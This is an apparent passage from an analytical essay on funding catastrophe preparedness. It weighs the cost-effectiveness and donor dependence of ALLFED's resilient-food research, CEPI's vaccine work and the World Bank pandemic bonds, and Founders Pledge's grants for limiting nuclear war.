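| Years for which the plan stays useful | 20 | 5 | $40 |
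| Cost of preparing | $100 million | $300 million | $30 |

The estimated cost per life saved depends most on the chance that governments would follow the plan. Halving any input except the cost doubles the cost per life saved, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. Historical records can narrow the estimates for the chance of an eruption or a crop failure. There is no comparable evidence on whether governments would follow a plan to feed people seaweed and sugar made from wood, so an estimate of 5% is no harder to defend than one of 50%.

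The result can still hold under fairly pessimistic assumptions. With the first three inputs all at their less favourable values, saving a life costs $1,000. GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, usually estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000. The cost in this example reaches that figure only when the yearly chance of disaster also falls to 0.2%. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues similarly found that three to five of the most important inputs in their own model had to be pessimistic together to reverse the conclusion.

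But unfavourable inputs may well occur together. For example, a government that has lost control will probably neither follow a plan nor gain much from trying. With all seven inputs at their less favourable values, the cost is $300,000 per life saved, or 60 times GiveWell's figure. The case for the research therefore depends less on its average result than on how likely these unfavourable values are to occur together.

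### A plan that someone must follow

Several criticisms concern conditions after the war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures in food, water, power and finance, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. According to a study that ALLFED summarises, frozen city pipes alone might cut off water for more than two billion people. A plan that assumes working ports and ministries would be least useful in the worst-damaged places.

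Trade matters even to countries with plenty of food. Sözcü's *Küresel bir çöküşten kurtulma şansı en yüksek olan 7 ülke*, a Turkish newspaper article, reports an analysis of 38 island countries under 150 Tg of soot. Australia could still produce 16,069 kilocalories per person per day, enough to feed about seven people at the study's threshold of 2,200. But Australia and New Zealand both import fertiliser, machinery and fuel, and New Zealand lost its only oil refinery in 2022. Without shipping, surplus food could not reach people abroad, and without imports the surplus might shrink.

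ALLFED works with governments on national plans, and it also develops tools that communities could make themselves if institutions failed. Supporters argue that the plans could help preserve order, because leaders who know that enough food can be grown have less reason to ban exports, and their citizens have less reason to hoard. This is plausible for a moderate shortage, but less so in the worst case, when a government would be asking people to trust farms and factories that did not yet exist.

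Advance work may also make governments more likely to follow a plan. Denkenberger's team advised the United Kingdom, Argentina and the Swedish presidency of the Nordic Council in 2024, but in November 2025 ALLFED accepted that the policy and economic side of its proposals still needed work. Preparing for famine might make leaders less careful to avoid war, though this worry applies to every grant made in case prevention fails.

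The people who made the cost estimates have a stake in them. Denkenberger runs ALLFED and co-wrote both models. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Allfed Institute* list Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the comparison with AI safety, as a director of ALLFED. They record no pay for either man, so the likelier bias is attachment to an idea they have worked on for years. A survey of other researchers only partly corrects for this because the field is so small. According to ALLFED, one review found that four of the field's ten most prolific authors were associated with the organization.

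Outside assessments are less enthusiastic but mostly favourable. ALLFED links to several in its appeal:

- CEARCH, a group that compares charitable causes, considered campaigns for better government policy the most promising option, at about 30 times the cost-effectiveness of a typical GiveWell charity. At $5,000 per life for the latter, that is about $170.
- Vasco Grilo judged the work to be within the same order of magnitude as GiveWell's top charities. Commenting on ALLFED's emergency appeal earlier in 2025, he rated donations to ALLFED roughly equal to them and policy advocacy about four times better.
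- Marie Buhl, at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that demonstrating rapid food production would cost $260 million for each 0.01% by which it reduced existential risk. Her 70% range ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.
- Nuño Sempere disagreed strongly with ALLFED's figures but found the case for an organisation in this area "relatively solid".

Grilo's rating implies about $5,000 per life, more than twelve times the upper end of Denkenberger and Pearce's published range. Buhl's central estimate beat her team's threshold of $500 million, but it would have failed if the cost had been twice as high, and the top of her range is more than 1,000 times the bottom. Both estimates that assess policy work separately rank it above the other work. That fits the table above, because persuading governments addresses the weakest input, which another paper on food may not do.

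Some of the assessors also have ties to ALLFED or its funders. Grilo co-wrote one of ALLFED's seaweed studies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for years ALLFED's main donor, has also supported Rethink Priorities and the Unjournal, which arranged an expert review of the research. These ties don't make the assessors' judgments wrong, and Grilo's is among the least favourable. But a donor who wanted an independent check would have to pay economists and disaster planners without such ties.

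### Relying on a few donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants come mostly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $1.16 million for ALLFED in 2023, $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025. *ALLFED emergency appeal* (Denkenberger, 2025) attributed the decline to the fund's shift towards AI safety and sought $800,000 to avoid halving ALLFED's budget. ALLFED still halved its programmes and team that year. In November it needed about $400,000 more than it expected from large funders to sustain its core staff and main projects for a year.

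ALLFED had already lost one large backer when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX had financed the Future Fund, a charity that supported ALLFED (ALLFED, 2022). Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had never given ALLFED a grant.

ALLFED's finances look less desperate in the tax filings. At the end of 2024 the American charity had net assets of $1.76 million, or about 21 months of spending at that year's rate of $1.02 million, according to ProPublica. Some of the money may have been restricted to particular projects, and the filings may omit spending through an outside charity that used to handle ALLFED's accounts. Even so, ALLFED raised $2.53 million in 2023 and spent only $861,000, so it had savings when the lean years began.

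Denkenberger objected to the shift in funding, citing diminishing returns. He has always thought that AI safety should receive more money in total, but ALLFED needs less than 1% of what effective altruists (donors who try to do the most good per dollar) spend on AI safety. The next dollar could therefore do as much good in food research as in AI safety, especially as AI might make nuclear war, engineered pandemics or attacks on power grids more likely. This claim is more modest than the 99% confidence of 2022, and easier to accept. Money for food research dried up as donors became more afraid of AI, which, on his argument, makes that research more necessary.

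ALLFED regained some of its funding in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $562,000 from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn, who will give up to $92,000 more if ALLFED raises outside funds. Moskovitz is also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which had always turned ALLFED down. The firm recommendations total $581,000, about 1% of the $63.6 million round. They are for general support, so ALLFED could spend a sixth of the money on the growth-chamber experiment to test whether the crops grow as its models predict.

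## Vaccines prepared in advance and bonds that pay after an outbreak

Disease outbreaks happen often enough to test preparations for them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays laboratories and manufacturers to work on vaccines before anyone needs them. Governments, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, launched it in 2017. That year the World Bank also sold bonds whose buyers agreed to forfeit money to poor countries if an outbreak killed enough people. The bonds were a public scheme, but they show what a donor would get by buying insurance that pays cash instead of funding vaccines.

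Both efforts followed the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, which killed more than 11,000 people. About 15 Ebola vaccines were already in preclinical development (laboratory and animal studies) in 2014, yet it took a year to start the first field trials, according to *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases*. CEPI works to reduce this delay. Aid money was also slow to arrive, which the World Bank tried to fix.

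### Why companies wait

Suppose a company could spend $100 million developing a vaccine against a rare virus to the stage where its effectiveness can only be tested during an outbreak. If the virus has a 5% chance of causing an outbreak each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40%. If aid agencies would buy $50 million of vaccine after an outbreak, the company can expect $20 million in sales over those ten years, so it will sensibly spend the money on something else.

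These numbers are invented, but Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* describes the same problem for Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the main Ebola virus. Its outbreaks kill many of the people infected but happen too rarely to create a dependable market. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, attributes the lack of a licensed vaccine to this unreliable market rather than to any gap in the science.

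*Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* cites a minimum cost of $2.8–3.7 billion to take vaccines for epidemic diseases through phase 2a, the early human trials that test safety and immune response. CEPI began with a funding target of $1 billion, so it had to choose which vaccines to fund.

CEPI funds three kinds of preparation. One is candidate vaccines for particular diseases, which it wants to get through early trials before an outbreak. In 2018, for example, it promised the American company Inovio up to $56 million for vaccines against Lassa fever and MERS, a coronavirus disease. The plan included a stock of trial doses, so that an efficacy trial could begin as soon as people fell ill.

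Other money goes to platforms, standard ways of making vaccines in which scientists change only the part specific to the virus. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* puts CEPI's first call for platform proposals, in 2017, at about $140 million. If ten viruses each had a 5% yearly chance of an outbreak, and the outbreaks were independent, a vaccine for one of them would have a 40% chance of being needed within ten years, while the chance of an outbreak of at least one of the ten would be over 99%. A platform that suits all ten is therefore almost sure to be useful, but it starts later than a finished candidate because someone still has to design, make and test the new vaccine.

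Vaccine platforms matter even more for an engineered pandemic, because an attacker could choose or build a pathogen for which nobody has a vaccine candidate. Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that Richard Hatchett, who runs CEPI, argues for funding partly by citing threats that "bad actors" engineer with the help of AI. OpenAI now funds biosecurity work of its own.

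CEPI also pays for factory capacity. Its strategy for 2027–2031 aims to secure access to factories in several regions that could make 1–2 billion doses. This work supports the 100 Days Mission, CEPI's goal of having a vaccine ready for approval within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in Britain.

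### What the early grants did in 2020

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Twelve days later, with 581 confirmed cases worldwide, CEPI (2020) announced work on three vaccines against it. By then CEPI had committed a total of $456 million to vaccines and vaccine platforms.

Inovio received nearly $9 million for its COVID-19 candidate, according to Wistar Institute's *Wistar Joins Global Effort to Expedite Coronavirus Vaccine Development* (2020). The University of Queensland already had an agreement for up to $10.6 million for its platform, and Moderna received just under $1 million. Of the three, only Moderna's vaccine reached wide use. Queensland abandoned its candidate in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests.

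CEPI's grant to Moderna paid for the first batch of vaccine for human trials, which the company finished on 7 February. The grant was cheap and quick but probably not decisive, because someone else would very likely have paid for the batch without CEPI. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had helped design the vaccine and was preparing to run the trial. In April the US government awarded Moderna up to $483 million, almost 500 times CEPI's contribution (Moderna, *Award will fund development of mRNA-1273 to FDA licensure*, 2020). The grant may have saved some days or weeks.

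CEPI has a better claim to have made a difference at Oxford. *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023) credits CEPI's earlier funding of Oxford's MERS vaccine with helping the university switch quickly to COVID-19, and reports that the resulting Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine saved 6 million lives in its first year. If CEPI's early work brought the vaccine forward by one week, and the benefit was spread evenly over the year, that week saved about 115,000 lives. This is an upper bound, because other vaccines would have replaced some of the missing doses. Oxford also had other backers, including the British government, so it would probably have made a vaccine without CEPI.

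The largest COVID-19 grant that Halabi and colleagues list, up to $399 million, went to the American company Novavax. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not approve its vaccine for emergency use until December 2021, a year after the first vaccines reached the public. The delay shows how much of the premium can go to backups that arrive late, though it does not make the grant a mistake, since nobody knew in early 2020 which candidates would succeed.

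CEPI also required companies it funded to offer the resulting doses first to COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines between rich and poor countries. Small companies and universities accepted the terms most favorable to CEPI. Large companies such as Pfizer preferred to deal with rich governments, which offered more money and attached fewer conditions. COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but had shipped about 1.1 billion by mid-January 2022.

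This is a correlated failure, because the pandemic that made COVAX necessary also led governments to keep doses at home. The contracts were therefore least reliable when poor countries most needed them. Factories in more regions would help, provided that their governments allowed exports.

Halabi and colleagues had access to 28 of CEPI's agreements and interviewed nine of its staff, but did not interview the companies. Their work came from an external review that CEPI published. They don't estimate what would have happened without CEPI, so its effect on speed is a matter of judgement.

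### An Ebola virus without a vaccine

Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus during an outbreak in Uganda in 2007, and it caused another in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2012. When WHO declared an international emergency over a third outbreak on 17 May 2026, no vaccine against the virus had reached human trials.

CEPI (2026) responded on 1 June by committing up to $62 million: $50 million for Moderna, $8.6 million for Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, and $3.2 million for IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer. Further awards of up to $1.9 million, $8.5 million and $16.5 million brought the total to nearly $89 million by the end of August. CEPI said it was then backing five candidates.

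The 100 Days Mission would have had a vaccine ready by 25 August, the hundredth day after the emergency declaration. The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial in Congo on 30 November, day 197, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Congo had by then confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. Four months earlier the death toll had been 1,521, according to Nairametrics' *Ebola vaccine production gets $8.5 million boost as outbreak turns second-deadliest ever* (2026). Most of the deaths therefore came after 25 August.

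CEPI's earlier spending still appears to have helped. In 2014 researchers needed a year to start field trials, even though they had about 15 candidates. This time they needed six and a half months from the emergency declaration, and had no candidate in human trials at the start. CEPI already had agreements with Oxford, which used the platform behind its COVID-19 vaccine, and with the Serum Institute, which made about 620,000 doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Much of the money in 2026 came after the outbreak began, but it went to teams that could start at once.

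Torsten Feldt, a doctor of tropical medicine quoted in DW's *Ebola*, thinks the world had enough time after 2007 to prepare a vaccine and wasted it. The virologist Leonie Mayer agrees that the laboratory work could have been done earlier, but says that only an outbreak can prove that a vaccine protects people. She also says that funders cannot prepare for every pathogen, and that many researchers expected Sudan virus, another relative, to cause an outbreak first. In January 2026, CEPI and the European Union announced up to $26.7 million for vaccines that would each cover several of these viruses, including Bundibugyo, but this was a long-term project and the outbreak came four months later.

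Even with a finished candidate vaccine, there would have been some delay. Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the main Ebola virus, was available from the start, but its trial against Bundibugyo began only in October. Researchers had doubted that it would work well against the rarer virus, and evidence to justify a large trial emerged late. Trials also need staff, and the American government division that helped run Ebola vaccine trials in 2014 no longer exists, its former associate director Elizabeth Higgs says in WXXI News' *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026). A donor who paid only for vaccines might have no team to test them in an emergency.

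CEPI deliberately chose different technologies for its first three candidates. If each had a 40% chance of success and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 78%. The real chance is probably lower, because Ebola vaccines usually train the immune system to recognise the same surface protein. If immunity to that protein gave poor protection, the candidates could fail together.

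### The price of readiness

CEPI's plan for 2027–2031 costs $3.6 billion, and it had $1.1 billion of that when it launched its appeal in February 2026, according to Premium Times' *CEPI seeks $2.5bn to prevent future pandemic devastation*. In September, Norway pledged $106 million and Britain up to $134 million, which together would cover up to about a tenth of the remaining $2.5 billion. CEPI also has to fill gaps that governments leave. After the United States cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in 2025, CEPI provided $54.3 million to continue late-stage development.

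The appeal cites modelling in which a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have saved more than 8 million lives. If a pandemic on that scale has a 2% chance of starting each year, or roughly 10% over the plan's five years, a vaccine within 100 days would save about 800,000 lives on average. If the $3.6 billion raises the chance of having a vaccine that quickly by 10 percentage points, each life saved costs $45,000. An increase of 50 points would lower the cost to $9,000. Both figures are above the roughly $5,000 per life saved at GiveWell's top charities, though they leave out smaller outbreaks and any benefit after 2031.

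The plan looks far better to someone who counts economic losses. CEPI cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. The plan costs $720 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by about 0.1%. Governments so have a stronger reason to pay for CEPI than a donor who wants to save the most lives per dollar. Such a donor might do more by persuading governments to pay, as Buffett did for the fuel bank.

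### How the bonds worked

The World Bank's bonds supported its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a fund for poor countries facing an outbreak. The Bank promised more than $500 million of cover over five years (World Bank, 2017). Investors bought $320 million of the bonds. Other investors and insurers took on another $105 million of risk through swaps, which required them to pay if an outbreak met set conditions.

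A bond buyer paid the principal in July 2017 and received regular interest. The World Bank would return the principal after three years unless a severe outbreak occurred, in which case it would keep some or all of the money for the affected countries. This solved the problem that makes pandemics uninsurable for ordinary insurers, because the World Bank already held the money and buyers could lose no more than they had put in. It also limited the cover to a tiny fraction of the losses from a pandemic.

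The bonds came in two classes. Class A, worth $225 million, covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid a premium of 6.9% a year. Class B, worth $95 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and paid 11.5% because its investors were more likely to lose their money. Japan and Germany financed the premiums.

Investors in the pandemic bonds lost their principal if a measurable condition fixed in advance, called a parametric trigger, was met. Such triggers are common in bonds that cover hurricanes or earthquakes, where instruments can measure wind speed or shaking within hours. Payment can be fast because nobody has to assess the damage. The pandemic bonds relied on cases and deaths that countries reported to WHO. Countries with few laboratories take longer to count these, so those most in need of the money could also be the slowest to show that they qualified.

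For a coronavirus outbreak, Class B bonds paid out only after at least 250 deaths, and Class A bonds only after 2,500. The outbreak also had to be at least 12 weeks old, still growing, and responsible for at least 20 deaths in a second country. These conditions kept investors from losing money to small local outbreaks. But an outbreak that doubles every two weeks grows 64-fold in 12 weeks, so the bonds could pay only after the best chance to stop it had passed.

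### Congo and COVID-19

An Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people before it ended in June 2020. Deaths passed 250 within months. The bonds and swaps would have released $45 million at that point and $90 million after 750 deaths, but they also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Only a handful of people died in neighbouring Uganda, so Congo received nothing from investors.

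The condition penalised successful containment. Uganda's preparations and the work of the responders probably helped keep the virus from spreading there, which also prevented the payout. The rule was also odd for a country as large as Congo, where the virus could have travelled 1,000 miles to the capital without crossing a border.

The facility did help Congo through a separate cash window, funded by donors. A committee could release this money for outbreaks that didn't meet the bond conditions. Al Bawaba's *Pandemic Bonds* (2020) cites a report that poor countries had received $51.4 million by mid-2019. None of this can have come from the bonds, which had not yet paid. World Bank president Jim Yong Kim had promised in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). The committee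 could try to keep that promise, but the bonds could not pay that early under the conditions in their 386-page prospectus.

COVID-19 triggered the bonds barely three months before they expired. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and the 12-week waiting period ended on 24 March. In mid-April GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond finally triggers* reported that the outbreak had met the conditions. The bonds released $132.5 million, a total that Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* had calculated in March. With the swaps, the facility received about $196 million, which it shared among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

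The table compares what donors paid on the bonds with what they got back. It slightly overstates the premiums, because the payout came just before the three years ended.

| | Class A | Class B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | $225m | $95m | $320m |
| Premium per year | $15.5m | $10.9m | $26.5m |
| Premium over three years | $46.6m | $32.8m | $79.4m |
| Paid to countries in 2020 | $37.5m | $95m | $132.5m |
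| Received per dollar of premium | $0.81 | $2.90 | $1.67 |

If the swaps cost the same average rate, the premiums for the whole scheme came to about $105 million, close to the $114 million in interest that Al Bawaba reports. The $196 million payout therefore returned between $1.70 and $1.90 per dollar. It exceeded what the donors paid only because the worst pandemic in a century began seven months before the cover ended. If the pandemic had begun a year later, they would have paid about $105 million and received nothing.

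### Was it bad insurance or the wrong purchase?

Olga Jonas, an economist who coordinated work on pandemic influenza at the World Bank before moving to Harvard, was the best-known critic of the bonds. She argued in *Nature* that making them attractive to investors made a payout less likely (quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*). She also thought the money would do more good in disease surveillance and laboratories. An extract published by One Health Initiative (2019) cites World Bank analyses in which poor countries' spending on basic human and animal health systems returns 25–88% a year. At those rates, $105 million would produce benefits of $26–92 million a year, whether or not a pandemic came.

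Defenders replied that the bonds had a narrower purpose. Mukesh Chawla, the World Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, said in Financial Advisor's *Investors cash in on Ebola bonds that haven't paid out* that they filled the gap between the first response to an outbreak and large-scale aid. Euromoney's *The World Bank should care that the public does not understand* compared them to insurance policies, which pay only when an event meets strict conditions. GlobalCapital agreed that this bond was badly designed but disagreed that investors should never insure against disease.

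Euromoney is right that a refusal to pay does not by itself show that insurance has failed. But the gap Chawla describes opens in the first weeks of an outbreak, and the bonds could not pay out during the first 12 weeks. A different trigger could have fixed this, but investors demand a higher premium when they are more likely to lose their principal, so donors would have received less cover for the same money.

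The bonds' one advantage over savings was that they offered a large amount of cover from the first year. If a pandemic had struck that year, donors who set aside $35 million a year would have had only that much, while the bonds and swaps offered up to $425 million. By early 2020 the savings would have grown to about $105 million, compared with the $196 million that investors paid. But donors could have spent the savings in Congo in 2018, and again in January 2020. When an outbreak may still be containable, a smaller sum early should usually be worth more than a larger sum late. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue of bonds in 2020.

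Jonas's criticism also applies in part to CEPI. Surveillance and clinics help with every disease in every year, whereas a vaccine candidate may never be used. But health workers cannot contain a fast-spreading new virus indefinitely without a vaccine, and money cannot buy one that nobody has developed. CEPI prioritizes the work that takes longest, while the World Bank's scheme prioritized helping governments pay for staff, protective equipment and safe burials.

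Each kind of funding leaves a gap that the other could fill. In June 2026, within three weeks of the emergency declaration, Gavi approved up to $40 million from its First Response Fund to encourage manufacturers to make a Bundibugyo vaccine. It did not wait for deaths to pass a threshold. The money was ready almost six months before the first vaccine designed for the virus entered an efficacy trial.

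## Grants for the case where prevention fails

A nuclear war could escalate within hours, leaving no time to commission research on how to stop it. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, funds some of that research in advance. It prioritizes the worst scenarios and the stages of a catastrophe that other donors neglect.

Christian Ruhl set out the reasoning in Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*. "Boom" is the first use of a nuclear weapon in a war. Work to the left of boom on a timeline aims to prevent that first use, and includes disarmament and peace campaigns and the fuel bank. Work to the right includes plans for keeping a nuclear war small, ways of negotiating an end to it, civil defence (shelters and other protection for civilians) and research on resilient foods.

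### The argument from neglect

Ruhl argues that if a nuclear terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war 1 billion, preventing the war is worth 10,000 times as much, so donors should concentrate on the great powers. But nobody knows which projects make a great-power war less likely or less deadly. Experts disagree even about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would help, and there have been too few nuclear wars to tell. Donors who cannot compare projects directly can still look for neglected ones.

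To measure the neglect, Ruhl searched the nuclear grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation giving, and added grants he found elsewhere. He counted unclear cases as right of boom to avoid exaggerating the neglect, but such work still received at most a thirtieth of the money. Figures that a reader of the Founders Pledge report gave on the Effective Altruism Forum imply that, between 2012 and 2022, about $513 million went to work left of boom and $16.7 million to work right of boom.

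About three quarters of that $16.7 million paid for research on nuclear winter and emergency food. Of the grants Ruhl marked as clearly right of boom, only two concerned the fighting itself: $400,000 for research on controlling escalation and $600,000 towards a code of conduct for nuclear command systems. Together they make up about 0.19% of all the funding Ruhl counted, or 0.8% if every unclear grant is included. Work on limiting a war is therefore far more neglected than the headline figure suggests.

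The count is rough. The database may miss grants outside the United States, and one $500,000 grant appears twice with identical wording. Another reader argued that much research on the effects of nuclear war is meant to prevent one. If the $8 million that Rutgers University received for such research counts as prevention, the share for cases where prevention fails falls to about one in sixty.

Ruhl suggests that a donor's money might go 30 times as far on the neglected side. That would follow if returns diminish steeply, so that the next dollar does good in inverse proportion to what others have already spent:

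value of the next dollar = *k* ÷ *S*

Here *S* is the spending so far, and *k* reflects how important the goal is and how easily money advances it. If *k* is the same on both sides, the ratio is 513 ÷ 16.7, or about 31. If *k* is a thirtieth as large to the right of boom, the advantage disappears.

The ratio also depends on whether government spending is counted. Ruhl could not estimate spending on government work, much of which is secret. If governments had spent, hypothetically, $1 billion on each side, the ratio would drop from 31 to about 1.5. However, military planning may be a poor substitute for what a foundation would fund. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Ruhl that the command responsible for American nuclear forces approaches the subject by asking how to win. He thought officers were not necessarily trained in the psychology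 of escalation.

One forum reader objected that donors should also count future spending. A 0.1% chance of a full-scale war followed by $1 trillion of spending gives an expected $1 billion, almost twice what foundations spent on prevention in the period above. The objection is fair for food aid or rebuilding, where money would still be useful months later. It is weaker for a plan to stop the fighting, because money that arrives after the war has grown cannot pay for one in time.

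Neglect is a good sign only if other donors stay away for bad reasons. Acton thinks much of the neglect is political, because people on the left fear that admitting a nuclear war could be controlled would justify new weapons, and people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove. But some donors may doubt that the work is effective, or think it is dangerous.

### Weighting by the worst case

A project that seldom works can still be the better grant if it works when the most lives are at stake. Suppose 90% of nuclear wars would stay limited and kill 10 million people each, while 10% would become all-out wars and kill 2 billion each. The average war would kill 209 million people. The table compares three hypothetical projects that cost the same.

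| Project | Success in limited wars | Success in all-out wars | Average success rate | Average lives saved per war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent wars between smaller powers | 20% | 0% | 18% | 1.8 million |
| Stop a limited war from becoming all-out | 0% | 2% | 0.2% | 4.0 million |
| Prevent first use by any power | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4.2 million |

Stopping escalation succeeds only one-ninetieth as often as preventing wars between smaller powers, but it saves more than twice as many lives. It still saves more lives if it works in at least 0.9% of the wars that would otherwise become all-out. Nobody could say whether an untried plan would work in 2% of those wars or 0.5%.

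The third project complicates Ruhl's case. He points out that almost all the harm of a nuclear war would come well after the first explosion. But preventing the first use also prevents that harm, so at equal success rates prevention does slightly better. The scale of the worst case is a good reason to focus on great powers, but it does not by itself favour work on what happens after the first explosion. To be the better use of funds, that work has to offer more progress per dollar than prevention.

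Another reader doubted that philanthropists could influence decisions once a war starts, because a few leaders make them under enormous pressure. Ruhl accepted that this was probably the biggest problem, but expected some easy gains because so few people had tried. He suggested studying how to keep a war with North Korea from spreading, and how deterrence would work among three large nuclear powers.

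### A climate fund with the same method

Ruhl borrowed his approach, "robust diversification", from Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*. A donor who follows this approach combines strategies that tend to succeed in different circumstances and favours those that work under pessimistic assumptions.

Founders Pledge's *$50M Anonymous Donation Powers Climate Solutions in a Pivotal Moment* describes climate bets meant to help "even if popular strategies fail". Some left-of-centre American climate groups each receive more than $300 million a year, while all the conservative ones together receive about $30 million. In 2024 Founders Pledge's climate fund spent $8.7 million on building up a network of conservative groups, which would have the most influence under a Republican government, and Republicans won that November. The fund has also given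 $3 million in China for research on fitting coal plants with cleaner heat sources, which matters most if countries refuse to close the plants.

The conservative groups are a hedge because they gain access when the usual climate lobby loses it. Founders Pledge considers the grants critical to climate work after the election, though it is judging its own grants. An election at least gives donors a chance to see whether the hedge was useful. They may never get such a test for work on ending nuclear wars. Whatever made prevention fail, such as broken communications or deep distrust, could also make a ceasefire harder to reach.

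The climate fund is also much larger. It invested $40 million in 2025 (Founders Pledge, *Climate Fund Impact Report*, 2025), about 24 times what the catastrophic-risk fund granted that year.

### The 2025 grants

The catastrophic-risk fund made ten grants in 2025, worth $1.68 million. The amounts below come from Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

| Purpose | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
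| Research on ending a nuclear war | 1 | $400,000 |
| Unofficial talks on nuclear weapons | 2 | $290,000 |
| Unofficial talks mainly on AI | 4 | $640,000 |
| Journalism, training and government expertise | 3 | $350,000 |

Only the first of these grants, the largest at 24% of the money, is plainly right-of-boom work. It funds a one-year project by Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and Kori Schake at the American Enterprise Institute. They are studying how enemies could communicate and negotiate after nuclear weapons had killed civilians. They are also studying "dead hand" systems, which would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed a country's leadership.

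Founders Pledge developed the proposal with Lewis, who had reviewed Ruhl's report. A funder that creates its own projects can fund work that nobody has applied to do, but it then needs outsiders to judge the results. The best result would be a change in a government's war plans, which the public might never hear about.

Unofficial diplomacy, often called Track II, brings together retired officials and experts from rival countries. They can explore ideas that serving diplomats cannot raise, and they may keep meeting when official talks stop. According to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a session usually costs $100,000–300,000. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists give $1–4 million a year to programmes involving the United States, enough for three to 40 sessions. The fund's six diplomatic grants came to $930,000,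 so it supplies a large share of the field's very limited funding. The $1–4 million estimate is rough, and the fund has an interest in showing that the field needs money.

The best example of crisis communication dates from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised the alarm through unofficial dialogues. The message reached the US Defense Department, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to deny any such plan. If the account is right, the dialogues may have helped avert a dangerous mistake. But the account rests largely on one anonymous source, and the warning came before anyone had fired.

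The same contacts could help during a nuclear war if the participants were alive, could reach one another and still had access to their leaders, but none of this is certain. Statistical evidence that unofficial talks help is also weak. One study of conflict mediation found official talks about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial ones accompanied them, but governments may be more willing to allow unofficial talks in conflicts that are already easier to settle. Unofficial talks can also do harm by spreading disinformation or interfering with official negotiations.

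Founders Pledge and three partners set up a consortium that gives larger nuclear projects another source of money. Its first round drew nearly 500 applications, from which it chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million. That is a useful sum in a field where foundations together spend about $30 million a year, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*.

The catastrophic-risk fund has meanwhile put more money into preventing AI disasters. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes more than $1 million in grants for projects such as testing whether AI models manipulate people. The page for Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* also lists three grants from October 2026, totaling $250,000, for work on how AI or a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war. Most of this work is prevention, so the fund applies Ruhl's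 argument to only part of its budget.

### Could planning for war make it more likely?

Preparing for nuclear war could create moral hazard. Leaders may hold back in a crisis because they expect any nuclear war to become an all-out one. If advisers persuade them that a war could stay limited, they may be more willing to use a single weapon, or to push a rival until it uses one. Shelters could have a similar effect by making a war seem survivable. Preparation would then make wars more frequent, though less deadly, and a well-meant grant could do harm.

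Even a small effect on leaders could cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, the average war kills 209 million people. If planning cuts the share of wars that become all-out from 10% to 9%, that average falls to 189 million. But if planning also raises the yearly chance of war from 1% to slightly more than 1.1%, a change nobody could detect, expected deaths are as high as before. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, combines several forecasts into an estimate of about 1% a year, and cites another that ranges from 0.1% to 10%.

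Some evidence for the worry comes from China. In a 2019 article that Founders Pledge quotes, Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that Chinese experts do not believe anyone could control a nuclear war, and that this belief restrains leaders from even limited use of nuclear weapons. A dialogue that changed the experts' minds might remove that restraint. But Cunningham and Fravel also saw a danger in leaving Chinese and American beliefs so far apart, because the United States might underestimate how hard China would strike back.

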